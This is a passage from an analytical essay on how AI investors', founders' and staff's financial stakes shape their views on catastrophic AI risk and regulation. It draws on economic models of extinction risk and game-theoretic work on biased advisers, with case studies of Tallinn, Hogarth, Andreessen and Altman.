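If one investor could decide whether anyone built dangerous AI, fear of death would strongly deter them. Suppose the catastrophe in the worked example has a 5% chance of happening and would kill everyone. The fund expects a profit of $185 million, of which its managers keep 20%. If ten partners split that 20% equally, each expects $3.7 million. A wealthy partner who valued their family's survival at $10 billion would count a 5% chance of losing them as a cost of $500 million, and would refuse to let the AI be built.

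But no single fund makes this decision. If one declines, another will probably take its place, and the lab may lose only a few days. Suppose that delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. The lower risk is worth $10,000 to the partner, but declining costs the partner $3.7 million in lost earnings. If each of the world's eight billion lives is worth even $1 million, the same reduction is worth $8 billion to humanity. The partner therefore bears a full share of the cost of declining but gets almost none of the benefit.

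Disagreement among investors about the danger weakens the restraint further. If 95 of 100 funds reject a project as too dangerous, the other five can still pay for it. Investment in AI is therefore mainly evidence of what the least worried investors believe. Andreessen, for instance, has dismissed the idea that AI might try to kill people, so fear of death gives him no reason to hold back.

A rule that binds everyone solves the abstention problem. If the rule lowered the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4%, the same partner should value it at $100 million, far more than the investment would earn. An investor who fears AI can therefore buy shares in a lab and ask the government to restrain it without contradiction.

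### Tallinn and Hogarth

Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He also helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. In March 2023 he signed an open letter, published by the institute, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

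Tallinn has explained his investments as a way to have some influence over the labs and to displace investors who care less about safety. This is more convincing for the lead investor in a lab's first large round than for someone who buys a tiny share of a $30 billion round. It is also convenient, because it lets a worried investor keep the profits, although Tallinn gives a lot of money to AI safety research. Early funding from people who shared his worries also helped Anthropic become one of the companies that set the pace of AI development. Tallinn has publicly doubted whether anyone, including Anthropic, should be building such systems.

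Ian Hogarth was an investor in Anthropic when he called for a slowdown in an April 2023 essay. He wrote that he came home from a dinner with an AI researcher and thought about his four-year-old. He was angry that a few private companies were making decisions, without democratic oversight, that might affect every life on Earth. When he took charge of the British government's AI taskforce, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products rely on.

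These two cases show that some people fund a technology they think might kill them. But neither man is a typical venture capitalist, and we can't infer from two cases how common their view is.

### How much risk would be worth taking?

The economist Charles Jones has modelled how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simpler model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using AI until

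*value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk*

The right-hand side is 10. For an average American, the left-hand side is about 6, which is the value of a year of life (around $250,000) divided by yearly consumption (around $40,000). The left-hand side rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra spending.

In Jones's model, how long society should keep using AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, society should use AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold, with a one in three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, at a rate economists often assume, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. These results assume a 1% risk of extinction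 each year. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not start using AI. Jones describes the risk figures as made up for illustration.

A second model treats extinction as a single risk that society takes when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

| How fast extra income loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
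| Slowly | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, unless extra income loses its value slowly. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because people would be risking their lives to gain more years of life. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse than the same number of separate deaths, which would lower all the figures for justified risk.

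In these models, rich people should be more cautious than poor ones. In the simpler model, if extra income loses value at the rate in the table's middle row, an average American should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes ten times as much should accept only about 0.14%. This supports the idea that wealthy investors have good reason to be careful, at least if they want AI to make them richer. An ageing investor who hopes that AI will cure the diseases of old age has more to gain and might reasonably accept a higher risk.

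But Jones's models are about a planner who chooses for everyone, so they indicate what a rich investor should want from the law. They are a much weaker guide to what the same investor will buy, because one purchase hardly changes the total risk.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, draws partly on a later paper about how much to spend on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. The value of life in the earlier paper, around $10 million for a 40-year-old American, allows a rough estimate. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death would be worth $100,000 to each person, or about $34 trillion across the United States. A rule that removed only a thousandth of that risk would be worth $34 billion, about half of Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2026. If the risk is anywhere near 1%, even a slight reduction can justify a rule that costs far more than any American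 transparency law.

### A backlash against the whole industry

A disaster that kills nobody can still cost investors money if it leads to harsh rules. Congress responded to the Hugging Face breach with a proposed "kill-switch" bill, according to The Next Web. A more serious accident could make licensing popular. Spreading money across many AI companies would give investors little protection, since a backlash could hurt all the companies at once.

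The fund of 30 startups described earlier brings in $840 million. If a backlash after a serious AI accident cut that by 20%, the fund would lose $168 million. A law like SB 53 costs such a fund almost nothing, so the fund gains if the law makes an accident even slightly less likely. A broad law that costs the startups $24 million in total would have to lower the chance of the backlash by about 14 percentage points to pay for itself, which is a lot to expect from one law. On these figures, a venture fund should oppose broad AI laws but support narrow ones that apply to the largest labs.

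Some investors think the warnings themselves cause the backlash. Kahn reports that Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for adding to the public's negative view of AI, which Baker fears is making it harder for AI companies to do business. Amodei replied that the main problem is a lack of trust, and that AI companies have yet to deliver the benefits they promised. If Baker is right, investors can partly protect themselves by changing how the industry talks about AI, but that won't help for long if agents keep breaking into other companies.

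A backlash also hurts only those who still own shares when it comes. A fund that expects to sell within two years has less reason to worry about one than Andreessen Horowitz, whose funds are long-lived.

### Founders and staff

The people who build frontier models face much the same financial risks as investors, but in different proportions. Forlini reports that OpenAI's employees and executives stand to receive millions or even billions of dollars from its planned listing. Much of their wealth is in one company, so an accident that ruined the company would hurt them more than a fund with 30 investments. But like investors, they can lose no more on the company than their shares are worth, and they have fewer other holdings that would suffer if the lab damaged the rest of the economy.

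The head of a lab can reduce the danger far more than any one investor can. Suppose five labs contribute equally to a 5% risk of extinction. A chief executive who closed one of them would lower the risk by up to one percentage point, 10,000 times as much as the fund that declined to invest. If the chief executive also valued their family's survival at $10 billion, that reduction would be worth $100 million to them. A founder with $10 billion of shares would still lose far more by closing the lab. The other labs would probably hire its staff and win its customers, so the real reduction in risk would be smaller.

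In SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, Jones says developers and investors such as Altman acknowledge that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Hogarth, who had talked to many of the industry's leaders, thought they continued developing it because they believed success would be hugely good for humanity, thought the result would be better if their own organisation was in control, and wanted a place in history. A founder who believes a less careful rival will otherwise get there first may think continuing is the safest choice for their own family.

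Most employees have no more influence over the total risk than a small investor does. An engineer who resigns usually gives up unvested shares, and the lab can hire a replacement. This may help explain why many of the AI workers who asked the government to prepare for a slowdown stayed in their jobs.

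## What the stakes tell a listener about each side's claims

Most people can't judge how dangerous advanced AI is, so they rely partly on people who know more, many of whom own shares in AI companies. A listener can still learn from these people, but how much depends mainly on whether they would have said the same thing even if it were false.

### What a predictable statement is worth

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk of an AI catastrophe is large, and then hears a venture investor call it small. Suppose also that investors like this one call the risk small 98% of the time when it is small, and 90% of the time when it is large. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the listener's new estimate:

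*new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the risk is large ÷ chance of it if the risk is small)*

The old odds of a large risk are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 90/98 gives new odds of 0.23. That is a probability of about 19%, down from 20%, so the investor's reassurance should hardly change the listener's mind.

If the same investor called the risk large, the listener should react much more strongly. Such investors give this warning 10% of the time when the risk is large and 2% of the time when it isn't, so the warning multiplies the odds of a large risk by five and raises its probability from 20% to 56%.

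The claims of lab heads are harder to judge, because people disagree about whether warning of AI's dangers helps or hurts their labs. Sacks thinks fear of AI helps Anthropic get regulation that benefits it. But warnings could also put off customers or lead the government to restrict the lab's own models. The table gives invented figures for both possibilities, and for a listener who thinks they are equally likely.

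| Statement | Chance if risk is large | Chance if risk is small | New estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Investor calls the risk small | 90% | 98% | 19% |
| Investor calls the risk large | 10% | 2% | 56% |
| Lab head calls it large, and warnings help the lab | 90% | 80% | 22% |
| Lab head calls it large, and warnings hurt the lab | 40% | 5% | 67% |
| Lab head calls it large, and the listener can't tell | 65% | 42.5% | 28% |

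A listener who can't tell whether a lab profits from warnings ends up much closer to 22% than to 67%. This is because labs that profit from warnings give them more often, so any particular warning probably comes from one of them.

A statement that hurts the speaker is more informative only if it would hurt an insincere speaker more than a sincere one. A company that spends $20 million campaigning for safety rules shows that it expects something worth $20 million, but this could be safety or profit. Letting outside evaluators work inside the company, as Anthropic promised in September 2026, is better evidence of sincerity, because a careless lab has more to hide. Amodei's claim that his proposals burden his own firm supports his sincerity only where the burden is real.

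### One biased adviser

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker faces no penalty for making it falsely. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what a listener can learn from one better-informed speaker who wants a somewhat different decision. The speaker in effect reveals only a range that contains the truth, and the ranges narrow as the two people's interests get closer.

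Suppose the head of a lab knows the risk on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely beforehand. The lab head wants the government to be 10 points more cautious than officials would choose to be. If officials believed whatever number the lab head reported, the lab head would add 10 to the true one. Officials would learn to subtract 10, and the lab head would then add more.

The lab head can credibly tell officials only whether the risk is above or below 30. Officials then act on the middle of the reported range, which is 15 for the lower range and 65 for the upper. If the risk is exactly 30, the lab head wants officials to act as if it were 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The lab head prefers 65 when the risk is above 30 and 15 when it is below, and so has no reason to lie about the range. If the bias were 5 points instead of 10, the lab head could credibly distinguish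 three ranges. With a bias of 25 points or more, officials would learn nothing from the lab head.

An investor who wants 10 points less caution can credibly say only whether the risk is above or below 70. If the investor offers reassurance, a listener can therefore conclude only that the risk is below 70. Reassurance from the lab is stronger because it means the risk is below 30.

These results depend on the speaker and listener sharing some interests. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4 Cheap Talk*, a speaker who wants exactly what the listener wants can reveal everything, while one whose gain is always the listener's loss can tell the listener nothing useful. AI investors and labs fall between these cases because they, like the listener, would lose from a catastrophe.

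### Two advisers who disagree

A second adviser can help, but it matters whether the listener can check the facts. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which people may withhold information but can't lie.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) found that when information is verifiable, a well-informed and suspicious listener may not need a second adviser. If a lab publishes nine of its ten test results, such a listener assumes the tenth was bad. But this works only if the listener knows the lab ran ten tests.

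Competition between advisers does not generally protect a listener who lacks such knowledge. It can if their interests are sufficiently opposed, because every relevant fact then helps some adviser who has a reason to publish it. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) examines the extreme case, in which whatever one adviser gains the others lose. In that case there is always an equilibrium where all the advisers reveal everything, meaning that none of them would gain by changing course alone. Real advisers won't necessarily reach that equilibrium.

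In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan studied a decision maker who consults two biased experts in turn. Consulting the second expert always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. A single round of advice never reveals everything, but a longer debate can if the experts may rebut each other. The letters about SB 1047 worked a little like such a debate. Wiener corrected Y Combinator's claim about jail, and later amended the shutdown clause whose wording Andreessen Horowitz had criticized.

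More advisers can also leave a listener worse informed. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when publishing verifiable information is costly, each adviser may reveal less if others reveal more. For example, a lab that expects a competitor to publish an expensive study of some danger has less reason to pay for its own.

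In most political arguments people can lie, but big lies are riskier than small ones. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) models two equally informed advisers who have opposed goals and face a larger penalty the further their reports are from the truth. In some equilibria the listener learns everything, but only by interpreting reports in implausible ways. In the more plausible equilibria, each adviser tells the truth some of the time. If their reports match, the listener learns the truth. If they recommend different decisions, at least one adviser is misreporting, and the truth lies somewhere in between.

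Agreement between opponents therefore deserves more attention than it usually gets. A listener can learn more from the overlap between the a16z roadmap and Anthropic's framework on expert testing than from either side's essays about the other's motives, though a16z risks little by agreeing to tests that can't block a release.

### Do investors and labs make good opponents?

Opposed advisers help a listener most when both know the facts, want different decisions, can answer each other and lose something by lying. Investors and labs answer each other constantly, but they meet the other conditions only partly.

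Investors and labs don't know the same facts. Anthropic knows how its unreleased models behave, while an investor like Andreessen can't reveal a bad test result he hasn't seen. A competing lab with similar results, or a government tester, can therefore check Anthropic's claims better than an investor can. Nobody knows the chance that AI will cause human extinction, so even completely honest advisers could reveal only the reasons for their guesses.

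Venture investors and AI labs sometimes want the same decision. A16z owns part of OpenAI, and the two took the same side on SB 1047. On whether a state should pass a strict law, they are like two experts with the same bias, so a listener who has heard from a16z learns little more from OpenAI. Investors don't always agree with the labs they part-own, and Lonsdale has attacked the policies of one he has a stake in, but the ownership makes agreement less informative.

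Both groups also gain when people believe that AI will soon be immensely powerful, because that belief helps labs sell shares and venture firms raise funds. They argue far more about whether such AI would be dangerous than about whether it is coming. Someone who wants to know whether the industry exaggerates its progress should also ask people who own no part of it.

Speakers also face little penalty for being wrong. Y Combinator's false claim about jail doesn't seem to have hurt any of the founders who signed its letter. A forecast about the next 20 years is even less risky for the speaker, who may have sold their shares by the time anyone can check it.

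Andreessen's firm creates better conditions for debate when it chooses investments. In *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts* (Ferriss, 2018), Andreessen explains that the partners attack one another's proposals and sometimes appoint a "red team" to argue against a deal. These critics share in the fund's profits, so they want the right decision even while arguing one side. Investors and labs that advise Congress have no such common goal.

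### Why an opinion might match a stake

When an investor says AI is safe or a lab founder calls for strict rules, three explanations are common: their stake shaped their belief, they took the stake because of their belief, or they are speaking strategically.

A stake can shape an honest person's beliefs, because people don't like to learn that their life's work is dangerous. Andreessen gave Ferriss a reason this might affect venture investors more than others. Hedge fund managers love hearing that they are wrong, he said, because they can reverse a trade the next day. Venture firms can't do that. His firm assumes that each investment will last at least ten years, and once it backs a company, it can't back that company's competitors.

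Sometimes people form their beliefs about AI before they have a stake in it. People who think AI is harmless are more likely to invest in it, and people who think it is dangerous but inevitable may join a lab that promises to be careful. Their beliefs are sincere and don't come from their stake, but the fact that many of them agree is weak evidence that they are right. If 500 of 1,000 young financiers worry about AI and only the other 500 become AI investors, every AI investor will be unworried, whether or not AI is safe.

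A strategic speaker says whatever helps, whether or not they believe it, and knows the statement may be false. Another speaker may believe the same claim because their stake has shaped their beliefs. A listener can't tell the two apart from a single public statement, but a leaked private message could reveal the difference.

Each explanation calls for a different response. If the stake shaped the belief, more evidence might still change the speaker's mind. If the belief came first, a listener should judge the original reasons for it. If the statement is strategic, the speaker will probably change it only if their interests change. The best public evidence for which explanation applies is usually what the person said before acquiring the stake.

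### Andreessen in 2016 and Altman in 2015

Andreessen (2014) argued on Twitter against the idea that robots would leave most people with nothing useful to do. Those posts were about jobs, but he discussed catastrophe in a 2016 interview that Ferriss later transcribed. Asked whether the dangers of AI were overblown, he answered, "Completely, 100 percent, yes."

He called the fear a "Promethean fallacy", after the Greek myth about the theft of fire. He argued that people always expect to invent the thing that will kill them, citing Frankenstein's monster and the golem of Jewish legend. He said every new technology had caused such fears and then turned out to be a useful tool.

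The interview took place seven years before a16z's reported investment in OpenAI and Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, so neither the OpenAI shares nor the fight over licensing can have created his opinion. But he already had money in AI. He named two drone companies that his firm had backed and mentioned a founder who had built a self-driving car. He raised the conflict of interest himself, saying that one could call it that or putting your money where your mouth is, and "we have both". He had also worked in technology since the early 1990s. The interview makes it unlikely that he adopted his view to serve those later interests, but we can't tell from it what he would have thought without a lifelong stake in technology.

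Andreessen also told Ferriss that people should hold strong opinions and drop them when the facts change. His own opinion hardly changed over the next ten years, even though AI changed enormously. In June 2026, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026) again discussed his view that many common fears of technology rest on a misunderstanding. This consistency suggests that he means what he says, but also that he would say it whether or not AI had become more dangerous, so his view is weak evidence about the danger.

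Altman's early writing suggests the opposite. He wrote *Machine intelligence, part 1* before OpenAI existed, while he ran Y Combinator, the startup investor that organised founders against SB 1047 in 2024. In it, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The second part followed in early March 2015, according to Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015).

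In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked every government to regulate the development of such AI, although he thought technology was often over-regulated. He wanted companies to periodically show a new agency what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, the law could require them to develop AI on computers cut off from networks and let outsiders review parts of the code.

Altman's job in 2015 gave him more reason to oppose regulation than to ask for it, yet he asked for it, so it is hard to argue that he invented the danger in 2023 to protect OpenAI. But he risked little by asking, since he thought superhuman AI was probably decades away. He also proposed generous research funding for groups that followed the rules, and he helped found OpenAI that December, so he may already have been thinking about a lab of his own.

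Altman's conclusions changed more clearly than his fears. In 2015 he wrote that a good outcome was possible but "not the default case", and that a little regulation would not make American companies lose their lead. *Governance of superintelligence*, which he wrote with Brockman and Sutskever in May 2023, stressed the tremendous benefits and argued that trying to stop the creation of superintelligence would be risky and difficult. Two years later he asked senators not to slow American companies down. OpenAI's success may have shaped this view of what governments should do, but Chinese competition and the usefulness of ChatGPT had also given him new reasons for it.

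Altman thanked "especially Dario" Amodei for reading drafts of both posts. So Amodei was discussing the regulation of superhuman AI six years before Anthropic existed, but we can't tell from the acknowledgement what he thought of the idea.

### Mistakes in discounting

The most common mistake is to treat a speaker's motive as proof that the claim is false. If a statement carries no information, the listener in the worked example should stay at 20%, not conclude that the opposite is true. An argument, unlike a bare assurance, can be good no matter who makes it. Andreessen Horowitz had an obvious interest in defeating SB 1047, but its criticism of the shutdown clause was still right.

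Discounting only one side can mislead a listener as much as trusting everyone. Suppose that, taken at face value, a lab's warning would triple the odds of a large risk and an investor's reassurance would cut them to a third. A listener who starts at a 20% probability would end up at 43% after believing only the lab, or at 8% after believing only the investor. In either case, the listener may feel properly sceptical for having discounted one side.

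Averaging the two sides' claims cancels their opposite biases only if those biases are equally large, and there is no reason to expect that. If the real risk is 4%, the investor says 2% and the lab says 20%, the average is 11%, nearly three times the real risk. In Vaccari's model, the listener doesn't average the two advisers' reports but follows the more extreme one, even when the advisers have similar incentives and costs.

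### Claims that need no trust

Some of the most heated disputes have been about facts that anyone can look up.

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| A law exempts startups | Compare its definitions with a company's revenue and computing |
| A bill would jail founders for mistakes | Read the penalties in the latest version |
| A lab opposes a bill | Read its letter to the legislature |
| Investors or labs fund a political group | Read its filings, which may not name donors to an affiliated nonprofit |
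| An open-weight model can help with hacking | Download the model and test it |

The date of a bill's text matters, as the dispute over SB 1047 showed. Readers should also look for the few companies just above a threshold.

Claims about a closed model are harder to check, because only the lab can grant full access to it. Vaccari used a theoretical model to compare adversarial court procedures, in which two opposed parties present the evidence, with inquisitorial ones, in which the court investigates. The inquisitorial procedure may work better when the parties can misreport. This is an argument for paying independent testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, instead of holding another debate between investors and labs.

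Government testers have interests too, including staying on good terms with the labs that give them access and the ministers who fund them. But outsiders with enough computing power can repeat their tests on open-weight models.
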